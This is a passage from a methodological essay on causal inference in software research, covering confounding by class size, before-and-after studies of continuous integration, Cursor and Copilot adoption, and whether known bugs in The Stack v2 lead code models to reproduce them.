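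Big classes need many connections, and they have more faults for other reasons. Class size then confounds the 0.4 association between coupling and faults, and the effect of coupling is 0.1.

In the second graph, coupling leads to size:

coupling → size → faults, with a direct arrow coupling → faults

Each connection to another class requires extra code, and the extra code contains faults. The 0.4 is then part of coupling's total effect of 0.5, and holding class size constant would remove four-fifths of that effect from the estimate.

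In the third graph, the job that a class has to do leads to both coupling and size, and coupling also adds to size:

coupling ← job → size → faults, with direct arrows coupling → size and coupling → faults

Suppose a one-unit increase in the job adds 0.8 to coupling and 0.5 directly to size, and each unit of coupling adds 0.4 to size. The correlation between coupling and size is again 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.8, and the other two correlations are also unchanged. But the effect of coupling is now 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.3.

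| What is true | Effect of coupling | Correct analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Size leads to coupling | 0.1 | Hold size constant |
| Coupling leads to size | 0.5 | Leave size out |
| The job leads to both, and coupling adds to size | 0.3 | Hold the job constant and leave size out |

Studying more classes would not help the researcher choose between these rows. If the third is true, the researcher needs to measure the job, perhaps from the written requirements. Popularity may pose a similar problem in a training corpus, if popular code is both copied more often and better checked.

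Zhou, Leung and Xu (2009), in *Examining the Potentially Confounding Effect of Class Size*, came closer to such a measurement. They used three measures of size, two of which are available during high-level design. In Eclipse, a large programming environment, all three gave similar results. Ignoring size usually exaggerated the link between a class's metrics and how likely it was to change, and for many metrics, controlling for size removed the link or reversed its direction. This weakens Evanco's point about timing, though a measure taken from a design may still be a result of that design. The outcome was changes of any kind, including new features as well as repairs.

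For some metrics, it is hard to draw a causal arrow between the metric and class size. Adding a method to a class adds lines by definition, so the number of methods and the number of lines partly measure the same thing. Furia and Torkar note that causal graphs assume probabilistic relations between variables and can represent purely deterministic ones only indirectly. It is unclear what it would mean to add ten methods to a class while holding its length constant, except that all the methods become shorter.

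The right analysis also depends on what the user wants to do. A tester choosing which classes to check needs only a good prediction. In the example, the regression with both variables gives the tester the same answer under all three graphs, which is that coupling adds little to the prediction once size is known. A manager who wants to limit coupling needs to know what would happen if programmers wrote the classes with less of it. El Emam and colleagues acknowledged in a footnote that design guidelines require a causal relationship, not just an association.

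### Larger samples

In *Does class size matter?*, Tahir, Bennin and colleagues (2021) re-examined the problem in 23 Java systems containing 11,444 classes and 6,603 defects. They treated size as a mediator and estimated how much of each metric's association with defects passes through it. To do this, they estimated the metric's link with defects, its link with size, and then the link of both with defects. They repeated the calculation on 5,000 random resamples of each system to see how much the result could vary by chance. The share passing through size was consistently significant only for coupling. For the other metrics, it was significant in some systems but not in others.

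Tahir and colleagues also observe that the earlier tests for confounding by size were really tests for mediation. As the product in the equation above shows, both kinds of test check whether the metric's coefficient changes when size enters the regression. The same limitation applies to their own study, which shows that adjusting for size regularly changes the estimate for coupling, but not that coupling makes classes larger.

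According to Tahir and colleagues, Gil and Lalouche found in 2017 that metrics may lose their predictive power once size is controlled for. In a doctoral seminar the same year, Lalouche (2017) described reducing a large set of metrics to a few uncorrelated components. Only the component that measured size stayed consistent across projects, or even across versions of one project. Lalouche argued that the other components were too unreliable to be valid measurements.

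Chowdhury, Holmes and colleagues (2022) were more optimistic in *Revisiting the Debate*, a study of 733,577 Java methods from 47 projects. They first showed why dividing each metric by the number of lines, as many researchers had done, does not remove the effect of size. McCabe complexity, one of the best-known metrics, is one plus the number of branching conditions. A three-line method with no branches therefore scores 1, or 0.33 per line, while a thirty-line method with five branches scores 6, or 0.20 per line. Dividing by size makes short methods look complicated, so the new score is still related to size, but in the opposite direction.

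When Chowdhury and colleagues included size in a regression instead, the other metrics still helped predict how much a method would change. Some worked only for certain methods. Nesting depth, for example, predicted changes better in small methods than in large ones, where it varies too little to distinguish one method from another. So the claim that size is the only useful metric is too strong, at least for predicting changes. A study of so many methods can detect associations that a study of 174 classes would miss. But these predictions do not show that flattening a deeply nested method would save its owners any work.

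Chowdhury and colleagues also criticise an experiment in which developers took less time to read code that followed certain rules, such as limits on nesting. The code that broke the rules was much longer, so they suggest that its length was why it took more time to read. The objection is fair if the experimenters happened to choose longer examples of code that broke the rules. But if following the rules makes code shorter, the time saved is a benefit of the rules.

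### Confounders that nobody measured

In the cases so far, the doubtful variable was in the data, but often it is missing. In Furia and Torkar's comparison of Java and Python, adjusting for programmer skill moved the estimate from −0.052 to −0.012. If nobody had recorded skill, an analyst could still ask how strong a hidden variable would have to be to produce the whole −0.052.

The bias from a hidden variable is again a product:

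bias = (effect of the hidden variable on quality) × (its difference between the two groups)

Given one of the two factors, the analyst divides to find the value of the other that would bring the estimate to zero, called the tipping point. Furia and Torkar worked through three scenarios:

| What they assumed | What it takes to reach zero |
|---|---|
| Skill has an effect of 0.835 on quality | A difference in skill of −0.062 |
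| Python and Java programmers differ in skill by −1.545 | An effect of 0.034 on quality |
| Each hidden variable has an effect of 0.170 and a difference of −0.150 | Two such variables |

The figures seem to mix two scales, so although all three tipping points look easy to reach, they may not show that the raw estimate is nearly worthless. The first two assumptions come from Furia and Torkar's estimates for skill. Multiplying them gives a bias of −1.29, which is impossible when quality runs only from 0 to 1. The 0.835 must be the difference in quality between the bottom and top of the skill scale, whereas the −1.545 is in standard deviations.

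The first tipping point is a gap of about 0.06 on the skill scale, which also runs from 0 to 1. Adjusting for skill moved the estimate by 0.040, which implies a gap of roughly 0.05 if skill has an effect of about 0.835. Measured skill therefore explained nearly all of the difference.

The hidden variables in the last row also have stronger effects than they seem to. The published interval around the raw estimate implies that the standard deviation of quality among projects in the same language is about 0.11. A single variable with an effect of 0.170 per standard deviation would normally produce a wider spread than that. So this scenario does not show that two weak confounders could overturn the result. Sensitivity analysis is still worth doing, because it replaces a vague worry about hidden variables with a number that critics can check. But judging whether that number is plausible requires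 knowing the scale and having some outside evidence about programmers.

The direction of causation is in question for skill, as it is for size. Furia and Torkar's graph has an arrow from skill to language, but they measured skill by how few of a developer's commits had bugs. If a language prevents certain bugs, the people who use it will look more skilled. Measured skill would then be partly a mediator, and the adjusted figure of −0.012 would leave out some of the effect of language.

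Furia and Torkar's second example, the effect of team size on how long a project takes, uses a more complex graph, with more arrows for the analyst to justify.

### Letting software draw the graph

Because the choice of what to hold constant depends on the arrows, researchers have tried to learn them from data. One common method links every pair of variables, then removes a link if the two variables turn out to be independent, either overall or with other variables held constant. It can also infer the direction of some arrows. For example, if coupling and deadline pressure are unrelated across all classes but become related once faults are held constant, the simplest explanation is that both lead to faults.

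This approach cannot choose between the first two graphs for coupling and size. Each pair of the three variables is related whether or not the analyst holds the third constant, so the software cannot remove any links or work out their direction. The data also give no sign of the third graph, because they don't include the class's job. Programs that draw further conclusions have to rely on extra assumptions, for example about the shape of the random variation.

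The results may also be unstable, as *Shaky Structures* warned, and the class-size data suggest why. In Tahir and colleagues' data, the correlation between coupling and the number of defects ranged from −0.20 in one small system, where it was not significant, to 0.50 in another. Software that draws a link between the two in the second system could easily leave it out in the first. Lalouche's finding that most components change between versions of one project suggests that a graph of an earlier version of the same program may be out of date. A researcher who uses such software should at least run it on several projects, versions and random subsets of the data, and distrust any arrow that appears in only some of the runs.

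Data are more useful for testing a graph that somebody has already drawn. Siebert explains that a graph makes a testable claim that certain variables are independent once others are held constant. For instance, if a graph shows no direct effect of coupling on faults, their association should vanish when size is held constant. The association remained in the 85 classes that El Emam and colleagues studied. This counts equally against the theory that size is a confounder explaining the whole association and the theory that coupling causes faults only by making classes larger.

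## Before-and-after studies of continuous integration and AI coding tools

Researchers who compare different classes or languages have to measure every confounder or guess how strong the unmeasured ones are. A repository's history partly solves this problem because it records what a project was like before its developers changed something. A researcher who compares a project with its own past does not need to measure the team's skill or the difficulty of its job, provided that these stay the same.

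But other things also change over time. Programs grow, volunteers leave and new versions of programming languages come out. Researchers therefore often add a second group of projects that did not make the change and compare how the two groups developed.

### Subtracting one change from another

Suppose that some projects adopt a new tool, and that the average number of warnings about their code rises from 100 to 130 over the next year. In matched projects without the tool, warnings rise from 100 to 115. Difference-in-differences subtracts the second change from the first:

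(130 − 100) − (115 − 100) = 15

A plain before-and-after comparison would have attributed all 30 extra warnings to the tool. The estimate of 15 depends on the parallel-trends assumption that warnings in the adopting projects would also have risen by 15 without the tool.

The two groups need not start at the same level, but if they don't, the estimate can depend on whether changes are measured in counts or percentages. If warnings rose from 100 to 130 among adopters and from 200 to 230 in the matched projects, the rise would be 30 in both groups and the estimated effect would be zero. In percentages, warnings would have risen by 30% among adopters and 15% in the matched projects, so the tool would seem to have raised them by 13% (130 divided by 115). Trends that are parallel in counts are usually not parallel in percentages, so the researcher has to decide which kind of parallel trend is more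 believable.

Earlier data can cast doubt on the assumption. For example, in the year before adoption, warnings might have risen from 80 to 100 in the adopting projects and from 95 to 100 in the others. The adopters' warnings would then already have been rising by 15 more per year, so the tool may have had no effect. Parallel earlier trends make the assumption more plausible but cannot prove it, because it concerns what the adopters would have done later without the tool. If a team installs a tool because it is about to rewrite its program, its earlier data may show no sign of the coming change.

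### Continuous integration

Continuous integration (CI) means merging changes into the main version of a program frequently, with a service that automatically builds and tests the program each time. Zhao, Serebrenik and colleagues, in *The Impact of Continuous Integration on Other Software Development Practices*, studied hundreds of GitHub projects that had adopted Travis CI, then the most popular such service. They dated each adoption by the first commit of the service's configuration file and followed the project for twelve 30-day periods on either side. For each outcome y, they fitted

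y = α + β × time + γ × after + δ × time since adoption

Here β is the trend before adoption, γ is any sudden jump at adoption, and δ is the change in trend afterwards. This design is called an interrupted time series. It has no comparison group, so the project's own earlier trend serves as the counterfactual. The estimates, converted from logarithms, are roughly as follows.

| Outcome | Monthly trend before | Jump at adoption | Monthly trend after |
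|---|---|---|---|
| Merge commits (which join separate lines of work) | +1.9% | Not significant | +0.3% |
| Pull requests closed (proposed changes, accepted or not) | +3.3% | Not significant | −0.1% |
| Issues closed (bug reports and other requests) | +2.1% | Not significant | +0.2% |
| Lines changed per merge commit | −1.2% | +25% | −3.3% |

Growth in pull requests and issues closed almost stopped after projects adopted Travis CI. To attribute all of this slowdown to Travis CI, we have to assume that growth would otherwise have continued at the same rate, so that after another year the projects would have been closing 47% more pull requests. But a team may well adopt CI because it is unusually busy, in which case growth would probably have slowed anyway.

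Adoption also tended to come with other changes. Zhao and colleagues saw projects switch to a new build system, reorganize their folders and restructure their tests at about the same time, so they left out the 30 days around each adoption. This keeps the clean-up work out of the data, but the new build system and tests remained in every later month. They call their method regression discontinuity, but that design needs an arbitrary cut-off, and each project chose its own adoption date.

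A comparison group can change a study's conclusion. According to *(No) Influence of Continuous Integration on the Commit Activity in GitHub Projects* (2018), merges made up a larger share of commits after 93 projects adopted Travis CI, but the same change occurred in 60 randomly chosen projects that did not use CI, so Travis CI alone probably was not the cause. Rodriguez-Cardenas and colleagues treat how testing evolves after CI adoption as a question about association only, which seems right for any study without a comparison group.

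Neither of these studies measured bugs. Soares, da Costa and Kulesza (2023), in *Continuous Integration and Software Quality*, used the number of bug reports as their outcome. They first drew a causal graph from the associations reported in 39 earlier studies. They then gathered a year of data from each of 148 projects, half using Travis CI and half using no CI service, and tested ten of the graph's predictions that certain variables would be independent once others were held constant. Five failed. The first graph, for example, linked a project's age to its volume of tests only through CI, but in the data the two were related even with CI held constant.

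Soares and colleagues revised the graph until every prediction passed. In the final version, a project's age influences its use of CI, number of bug reports, commit frequency, volume of tests and amount of discussion, so age is an important confounder. To limit its influence, they started the year of data for projects without CI at the median age at which the other projects had adopted CI.

The final graph also has an arrow from CI to bug reports, which they interpret as a direct causal effect, but their tests do not support this interpretation. Each arrow they added removed a testable prediction. The four that remained were all about merge conflicts, which occur when two developers change the same lines, and all four could hold even if CI had no effect on bug reports. The raw difference in bug reports between the two groups was not statistically significant either.

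Deciding what to hold constant is a problem here too. Soares and colleagues list commit frequency as a variable to adjust for, but they also describe it as one of the ways CI affects bug reports, which would make it a mediator. Like Go's race detector, a service that tests every change may also raise the number of bug reports simply by finding more bugs. The data for each CI project begin in the month of adoption, so the study doesn't use the project's history before then.

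### Projects that adopted Cursor

Cursor is a code editor with a built-in AI agent that can change many files, run commands and test the result. He, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, used difference-in-differences to estimate how adopting it affected open-source projects. They searched GitHub for Cursor's configuration files and kept the 806 repositories with at least ten stars. As with Travis CI, they dated adoption by the first commit of such a file. Most of the projects adopted Cursor between August 2024 and March 2025.

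To find comparable projects, the researchers estimated each project's propensity score, which is its probability of adopting Cursor given its history. The history included the project's age and its numbers of active users, stars, forks, releases, pull requests, issues and comments in each of six months, which let them distinguish a growing project from a shrinking one with the same current activity. They matched each adopter with up to three projects that had similar scores and the same main language but never adopted Cursor. This gave them 1,380 comparison projects.

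The equation gave an adopter a higher score than one other project between 83% and 91% of the time. He and colleagues consider this strong performance. It also means that adopters were quite unlike most projects, so good matches must have been scarce. When He and colleagues tried matching each adopter with a single project, many adopters got the same one.

The staggered dates create a further difficulty. Suppose that there is no underlying trend, and that the tool's effect grows with use. Project A adopts in February and project B in March:

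| | January | February | March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings in project A | 100 | 110 | 130 |
| Warnings in project B | 100 | 100 | 110 |

The tool added 10 warnings to each project in its first month. But comparing B with A from February to March gives 10 − 20 = −10, which wrongly suggests that the tool reduced warnings. Project A is a bad comparison because adopting the tool was still changing its own warning count. The traditional estimator for such data averages comparisons like this with valid ones, so its result can be biased when effects change over time.

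He and colleagues used a newer method that avoids this. They fitted an equation only to months in which a project had not adopted Cursor, with one term for each project, one for each calendar month, and several control variables. They used the equation to predict each adopter's figures without Cursor, then averaged the differences between the actual and predicted figures. The percentages below come from their estimates, and the 95% intervals come from the published standard errors.

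| Outcome | Average change after adoption | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Commits | +3% | −6% to +12% |
| Lines added | +29% | +4% to +58% |
| Warnings | +30% | +18% to +44% |
| Share of duplicated lines | +7% | −2% to +17% |
| Code complexity | +42% | +27% to +57% |

The gain in speed was large but temporary. In the first month, projects added three to five times as many lines as predicted and made 55% more commits. After two months, neither measure was significantly higher than predicted. Warnings and complexity stayed higher for the six months that He and colleagues tracked.

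They also tested whether the adopters were already diverging from the matched projects two to six months before adoption, and found no significant difference for any of the five outcomes. They left out the month just before adoption because a developer might try Cursor before committing a configuration file. The test rules out a large earlier divergence, but people may still have installed Cursor because they were about to start a burst of work, which would also produce a jump in the first month. Half of the adopting projects had three or fewer contributors, so one person's plans could easily change a project's figures.

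It is also unclear how much anyone used Cursor, because a configuration file shows only that somebody tried it. When He and colleagues kept only projects in which the people who edited Cursor's files had made at least 80% of the commits, the effects on warnings and complexity were stronger, as one would expect if Cursor caused them. They also looked separately at months in which someone had edited those files, and in those months the gain in speed lasted. This check is weaker, because people edit configuration files in months when they are working on the project anyway.

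The warnings came from SonarQube, a program that examines code without running it and flags possible problems with reliability, security and maintenance. Some warnings are false alarms, and many concern code that works but is hard to maintain. A 30% rise in warnings therefore does not mean 30% more defects, which He and colleagues did not count. Complexity, which measures how hard code is to follow, is an even less direct measure of failures.

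It is also unclear how much of the rise is due to there being more code. In a second analysis, which controlled for lines of code and the previous month's outcome, He and colleagues found no effect of Cursor on warnings and a 9% increase in complexity. They conclude that most of the extra warnings came from the extra code. But according to their methods section, the first analysis also controlled for lines of code and still found a 30% rise, so the two results are hard to reconcile. A team deciding whether to adopt Cursor needs to know the total effect, including any warnings that come with extra code, and neither analysis clearly estimates it.

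He et al. think the gain in speed disappeared because many developers tried Cursor, became frustrated and stopped using it. If so, the average after a few months is weak evidence about teams that kept using it. They also estimate that more complex code slows later work, but complexity would have to rise about threefold to cancel the gain, which they consider unlikely.

Later tools may have different effects, and the models behind Cursor have improved a great deal since 2025. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026) extends the approach to agents that work more independently than an assistant in an editor, and examines whether their effects depend on a project's earlier use of AI tools. Earlier use matters because the comparison projects in the Cursor study may also have used AI. He and colleagues found signs of other AI tools in 382 of their 806 adopters, and some tools leave no trace. They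 therefore describe their estimate as the effect of Cursor compared with ordinary practice at the time, which already included some AI.

Untreated projects are also becoming harder to find. *Agentic Much?* (Robbes, 2026) estimated that 22% to 29% of 128,018 GitHub projects had adopted coding agents, only months after such tools became common. The newer agents often appear as co-authors of commits, so researchers can sometimes tell which changes an agent worked on, whereas a configuration file gives only an adoption date for the whole project.

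### Languages that Copilot supported

Projects chose whether and when to adopt Travis CI and Cursor. *The Impact of Large Language Models on Open-Source Innovation* (Yeverechyahu, Mayya and Oestreicher-Singer, 2024) studies a case in which GitHub made the choice instead. When GitHub launched Copilot, an AI tool that suggests code, in October 2021, it supported Python but not R, another language popular for data analysis. The underlying model could also handle R, but GitHub left it out for business reasons, such as the prospects for corporate licences and customer support. The actions of individual R packages' maintainers did not affect this decision.

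Yeverechyahu and colleagues matched 1,187 Python packages to the same number of R packages with similar earlier activity. They ended the study period at the end of 2022, when ChatGPT gave R programmers an AI tool too. Python packages averaged 17.2 commits a quarter before the launch, which added an estimated 6.8, or 40%. Another method, which weights the R packages so that their earlier trend resembles Python's, gave an estimate of 28%. New releases rose by only 10% to 13%, so part of the extra activity may have been smaller or less important changes.

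Commits that added no new function accounted for 6.0 of the 6.8 extra commits. When the researchers had a language model classify the commit messages instead, maintenance, which includes bug fixes, rose more than the development of new code. By Ray and colleagues' measure, more bug-fixing commits would make Python look more prone to defects. But Copilot may have made it easier to repair old bugs, so the rise in maintenance does not show whether the code got better or worse.

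The effective sample is also smaller than 1,187 pairs of packages, because GitHub made only one decision about Python and one about R. Anything else that affected Python and not R in the same year, such as growing interest in machine learning, would have affected all the Python packages at once. The statistical tests do not allow for this because they treat the packages as independent.

Yeverechyahu and colleagues tried to address the problem in two ways. First, they compared the Python packages with the same packages in 2016 to 2018 and found an increase of 20% to 27%. This removes the effect of differences between Python and R, but not the effect of any boom in Python that happened to start in late 2021. Second, they compared Rust, which they say Copilot supported, with Haskell, which it did not, and again found an increase.

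How to interpret the Rust result depends on what counts as support. *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (Xu, Medappa and colleagues, 2025) lists the five languages that GitHub endorsed for Copilot's technical preview in June 2021 as Python, JavaScript, Ruby, TypeScript and Go, but not Rust. If Copilot did not favour Rust, the increase in Rust is a reason to suspect that something other than Copilot caused the increase in Python.

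Xu and colleagues used the same division to study rework, a measure closer to quality. They defined it as the number of commits that developers added to a pull request after first submitting it. They examined 2,755 repositories owned by Microsoft, GitHub's parent company, whose employees were among the few people with early access. After adjustment for the number of pull requests, rework rose by 2.4% in the endorsed languages relative to the others. Reviewers may have found more to correct, but Copilot may also have made it easier to respond to their comments.

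They also report that core contributors, the quarter of contributors who were most active before the launch, made 19% fewer commits afterwards, while the least active contributors made more. They attribute this to Copilot, which they think left core contributors with more code to review. Some of this pattern would probably have appeared without Copilot, because people chosen for being unusually active in one year tend to be less active in the next, and the least active tend to become more active. A comparison with core contributors in the other languages would remove this effect, but the published equation has no term for how those contributors' activity changed.

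### The nearest thing to a coin flip

The Copilot comparison is the closest of these designs to random assignment. GitHub chose which languages to support, and few maintainers would rewrite a package in Python to get Copilot. So the main worry about Cursor, that people adopt a tool because of what they are about to do, hardly applies. GitHub's choice was still not random, since it probably favoured languages with many commercial users, and four languages are too few for such differences to average out.

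The Cursor study has the opposite strengths. It covers hundreds of separate adoption decisions made at different times, so an event in a single month or a single language is unlikely to explain the result. It also has better data on who used the tool. But adopters chose when to start using Cursor, and the reasons for their timing could also have affected the outcome. Matching on past activity cannot rule this out. The interrupted time series is weaker than either because it assumes that a trend would have continued and has no other projects to test that assumption against.

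A stronger design would have been possible in 2021, when access to Copilot's preview was limited. If GitHub had chosen among applicants at random, researchers could have compared those who got in with those who didn't. They would still have needed a record of actual defects, which none of the Cursor and Copilot studies had. Nobody randomized the adoption dates in these studies, but a developer does something similar when shuffling the files a model will train on.

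## Known bugs in The Stack v2 and the bugs that models write

To find out whether buggy training code leads a model to write bugs, researchers first have to find the bugs in the training corpus. They can do this for The Stack v2 because Lozhkov and colleagues published identifiers for its source files. The corpus has no commit messages or later versions of its files, but many of the files also appear in other projects, where someone may have fixed them.

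### Fixes that never reached the corpus

In *Cracks in The Stack*, Jahanshahi and Mockus (2025) searched for such repairs in World of Code, a database of version histories from nearly all public projects. Git computes a fingerprint from each file's contents, so identical files have the same fingerprint in every project. For each change to a file, World of Code links the fingerprints from before and after the change to the commit message. If someone in any project later changed a file that is in The Stack v2, a search for the original file's fingerprint finds the newer version.

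Jahanshahi and Mockus counted the older version as buggy if the message contained a word such as "fix" or "bug", and as vulnerable if the message gave a CVE number, which identifies an entry in a public catalogue of security flaws.

| | Full corpus | Deduplicated version |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct files | 583 million | 87 million |
| Share with a newer version | 17.3% | 10.2% |
| Share of those that a fix had changed | 17.3% | 14.4% |

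Multiplying the two shares gives about 17 million buggy files in the full corpus (3%) and 1.3 million in the deduplicated version (1.5%). These totals are rough because the first share comes from a random 1/128 of the files and the second from a random 1/128 of the commits that changed them. A sample of commits is more likely to include a file that many commits changed. The commit sample contained 5.07 million files with newer versions, and multiplying that by 128 gives 649 million, more than the whole corpus. The share of fixes therefore gives extra weight to files that people changed in many projects.

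The labels are also imperfect. Three of the 20 commits that Jahanshahi and Mockus checked by hand were not clearly fixes, and the average fix in the full sample changed about six files, some of which probably had no bug.

The count of known vulnerabilities is more reliable because it covers the whole deduplicated version of The Stack v2. Jahanshahi and Mockus found 19,944 files, about one in 4,400, that someone later changed in a commit that included a CVE identifier. These commits covered 6,947 different vulnerabilities.

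Most of the outdated files are probably copies. Lozhkov and colleagues took each project's latest commit as of September 2023, but the median date of the newer versions was June 2020. If a developer copies a file into another project and someone later fixes a bug in the original, the copy doesn't update automatically. *File-Level Copying Is an Implicit Dependency in Open Source* (2026) cites a study in which patches took a median of 27 weeks to reach other variants of a copied file.

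A file without a later fix may still have bugs. About 58% of the files in the full corpus are first versions that nobody changed, which Jahanshahi and Mockus take as a sign that few people used them. They did not test whether any of this code harms a model, and they note that direct evidence that it does is lacking. *Taught by the Flawed* (2025) looks for such evidence by training a model on filtered code.

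### The same statement with and without its bug

In *Large Language Models and Simple, Stupid Bugs*, Jesse, Ahmed and colleagues (2023) checked whether models repeat mistakes that programmers once made. Their data came from *How Often Do Single-Statement Bugs Occur?*, in which Karampatsis and Sutton (2019) searched 1,000 popular Java projects for bugs that a developer fixed by changing one statement. Typical examples are a call to the wrong function, a wrong number or a missing condition. Jesse and colleagues removed duplicates and any bug whose fix came with other changes, which left 16,899 bugs, each paired with its fix.

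For each pair, the researchers gave a model the code before the faulty statement and compared its continuation with the buggy and fixed versions. The larger version of Codex, the OpenAI model behind the early Copilot, wrote the known bug in 4,452 cases, the fix in 2,267 and something else in 10,180. The largest CodeGen model wrote the known bug in 4,299 cases and the fix in 3,296. The researchers read 401 of each model's continuations that matched neither version and judged about 90% of them to be wrong in some other way.

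Codex's ratio of two bugs to every correct statement was measured only at places where a programmer had made a mistake. Karampatsis and Sutton found only one such bug in every 1,600 to 2,500 lines. A model that imitates programmers well will make unusually many mistakes in those places. To measure how often a model writes bugs in general, researchers would also need prompts that stop where the programmer wrote correct code.

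*LLMs are Bug Replicators* (2025) has the same limitation. Seven models completed bug-prone code correctly about as often as they wrote a bug, and 44% of their bugs were identical to the historical ones. But a short statement often has only a few plausible wrong versions, so a model can make the same mistake as a programmer without having seen it.

Jesse and colleagues could not check Codex's training data, because OpenAI had not published it. Developers had fixed all the bugs by February 2019, and OpenAI collected the data in 2020 or later. The researchers therefore thought that the data was more likely to contain the fix than the bug, which makes it harder to explain why Codex wrote the bug more often.

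### Testing what a model has seen

*Model See, Model Do?* (Al-Kaswan, Spiess and colleagues, 2026) used the same 16,899 pairs with models whose training code is largely public. The models were three sizes of StarCoder2, plus Mellum-4B and SmolLM3, which were trained on The Stack v2 and other data. The choice was limited because only two of the 50 best models on one coding benchmark had open training data, and both were versions of StarCoder2.

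To find out which statements were in the corpus, they used a test from *Data Portraits* (Marone and Van Durme, 2023) that avoids searching the full text. The software cuts every file into consecutive 50-character tiles, ignoring spaces and line breaks. It turns each tile into several numbers, which are positions in a very long row of bits, and switches on the bits at those positions. To test a 50-character string, it computes the string's numbers and checks the bits at those positions. If any bit is off, the string is not among the tiles, and if all of them are on, it almost certainly is, with about one false alarm per thousand tests.

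The test misses a string that is in the corpus but lies across the border between two tiles. Any string of 99 characters contains at least one whole tile, so Al-Kaswan and colleagues lengthened shorter statements to 99 characters with surrounding code from both sides.

This solution can put a pair in the wrong group. Suppose a statement has 39 characters and the researchers add 30 characters of surrounding code on each side. A tile at the start of this string covers the 30 characters before the statement and the first 20 of the statement. If the bug and the fix differ only in the last 19, the tile matches both, and the test will count both as seen even if only one was in the corpus.

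The test can also miss exposure. It does not detect a copy with a renamed variable. Lozhkov and colleagues also trained StarCoder2 on pull requests, which show code before and after a change, so its training data may include a bug or fix that was in none of the source files.

Al-Kaswan and colleagues sorted the pairs into four groups:

| In the corpus | Pairs | Share | Average number of commits before the fix |
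|---|---|---|---|
| Neither version | 11,286 | 67% | 4,735 |
| Both versions | 2,169 | 13% | 9,328 |
| Only the bug | 1,109 | 7% | 14,152 |
| Only the fix | 2,335 | 14% | 6,373 |
| All pairs | 16,899 | 100% | 6,169 |

The corpus contained the bug for 19% of the pairs and the fix for 27%. This supports what Jesse and colleagues suspected about Codex, at least for The Stack v2. If these models write more bugs than fixes, it is not simply because the corpus contains more of the bugs.

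### What the models wrote

Al-Kaswan and colleagues had each model continue every prompt five times, with some randomness, and looked for exact matches to the bug or the fix. Bugs outnumbered fixes in all four groups. The models most often wrote the bug without ever writing the fix when only the bug was in the corpus, and least often when neither version was. Having only the fix in the corpus made StarCoder2 write it slightly more often and made almost no difference to SmolLM3.

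The group with neither version in the corpus is the closest to an untreated group, and even there the models wrote more bugs than fixes. A model can therefore make the mistake without having seen the exact statement. The remaining question is whether seeing it makes the mistake more likely.

Researchers can also compare the two versions without having the model write anything, because it gives a probability for every token in each of them. There are several ways to combine these probabilities into a score. For StarCoder2 with 7 billion parameters, the table shows how often the fix scored higher than the bug:

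| Score | Only the fix seen | Both seen | Neither seen | Only the bug seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean of the token probabilities | 62% | 51% | 57% | 44% |
| Arithmetic mean | 60% | 49% | 54% | 38% |
| Lowest token probability | 68% | 73% | 76% | 78% |
| Highest token probability | 58% | 65% | 63% | 70% |
| Number of tokens (a baseline) | 59% | 53% | 54% | 48% |

The geometric mean results are fairly consistent with a causal reading. When neither version was in the corpus, the fix scored higher in 57% of pairs. That share was 13 percentage points lower when only the bug was in the corpus, and 5 points higher when only the fix was. If exposure caused these differences and its effects added up, the share for pairs with both versions in the corpus would be 57 − 13 + 5 = 49%, close to the actual 51%.

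Judged by lowest token probability, the model unexpectedly favours the fix more often when it has seen only the bug (78% of pairs) than when it has seen only the fix (68%). The other two models show the same pattern, and the gap is too large to be chance. If the gap were causal, training on a bug would make a model favour the fix, which is hard to believe.

This score favours the fix in every group, so Al-Kaswan and colleagues suggest that it captures something fundamental about correct code. But if exposure did not affect the score, the figures should be similar in all four groups, and there is a gap of 10 points. A simpler explanation is that the groups contain different kinds of pairs.

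Ties may also affect the percentages. A bug and its fix share most of their tokens, so the least probable token is often the same in both. Among pairs where the bug was a wrong number and only the fix was in the corpus, the geometric mean of Mellum's token probabilities was higher for one version in 118 cases, but the lowest token probability was higher for one version in only 35, presumably because the rest were ties. If the percentages count ties as wins for the fix, they exaggerate the preference for correct code, most of all in the group with the most ties.

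There is also reason to doubt some of the figures for Mellum. Perplexity, another score in the study, is one divided by the geometric mean, so the two scores must always favour the same version. But for pairs where only the bug was in the corpus, the fix scores better in 58% of cases by perplexity and in 47% by geometric mean, so at least one of these numbers is wrong. Al-Kaswan and colleagues' claim that Mellum still favours fixes by perplexity after seeing only the bug is therefore doubtful.

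They also conclude that a model "knows" that the fix is more probable but may still write the bug because of how it picks tokens. Their scores do not establish this. The chance that a model writes a particular statement is roughly the product of its token probabilities, and none of the scores in the table is that product. Suppose a bug has two tokens, with probabilities 0.5 and 0.3, and its fix has four, with probabilities 0.9, 0.35, 0.4 and 0.9. The fix has the higher geometric mean (0.58 against 0.39) and the higher lowest probability (0.35 against 0.3), but the model will write the bug 15% of the time and the fix only 11% of the time. Fixes that add a condition or an argument are longer than the bugs they replace, so a fix probably often scores higher than the bug even though the model is less likely to write it.

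### How the four groups differ

The last row of the table is the clearest evidence that the groups differ in more than exposure. It shows a baseline that ignores the model's probabilities and picks whichever version has more tokens. This baseline picks the fix in 59% of pairs when only the fix was in the corpus and in 48% when only the bug was. Training a model on a statement cannot change the statement's length, so the 11-point gap must come from the pairs themselves or from how the test sorted them. The gap in the geometric mean between the same two groups is 18 points, and we do not know how much of it has a similar cause.

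The two groups of pairs also differ in their types of bug. Wrong numbers were more common among pairs where only the bug was in the corpus (158 cases) than among those where only the fix was (118). Al-Kaswan and colleagues also broke down the results by type, which controls for this difference. For wrong numbers, when only the fix was in the corpus, Mellum's geometric mean favoured the fix in 87 pairs and the bug in 31. When only the bug was in the corpus, it favoured the bug in 102 pairs and the fix in 56.

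This is probably the study's best evidence that exposure matters. It is rarely clear from the preceding code whether a time limit should be 30 or 60 seconds, so a model that favours the number in its corpus may well have memorized it. For some other types of bug, exposure hardly seemed to matter. When the mistake was in an operator, such as the "not" that reverses a condition, Mellum favoured the bug by 18 to 5 even when only the fix was in the corpus.

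The most worrying difference is how long the bugs lasted. Pairs with only the bug in the corpus went through an average of 14,152 commits before the fix, more than twice the average for all pairs. A bug that lasts longer gives people more time to copy it. But a bug may also last because it looks right, and a model is more likely to write a statement that looks right, whether or not it was in the corpus. The graph would then be

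bug in the corpus ← how natural the bug looks → model writes the bug

and comparing the groups would exaggerate the effect of exposure.

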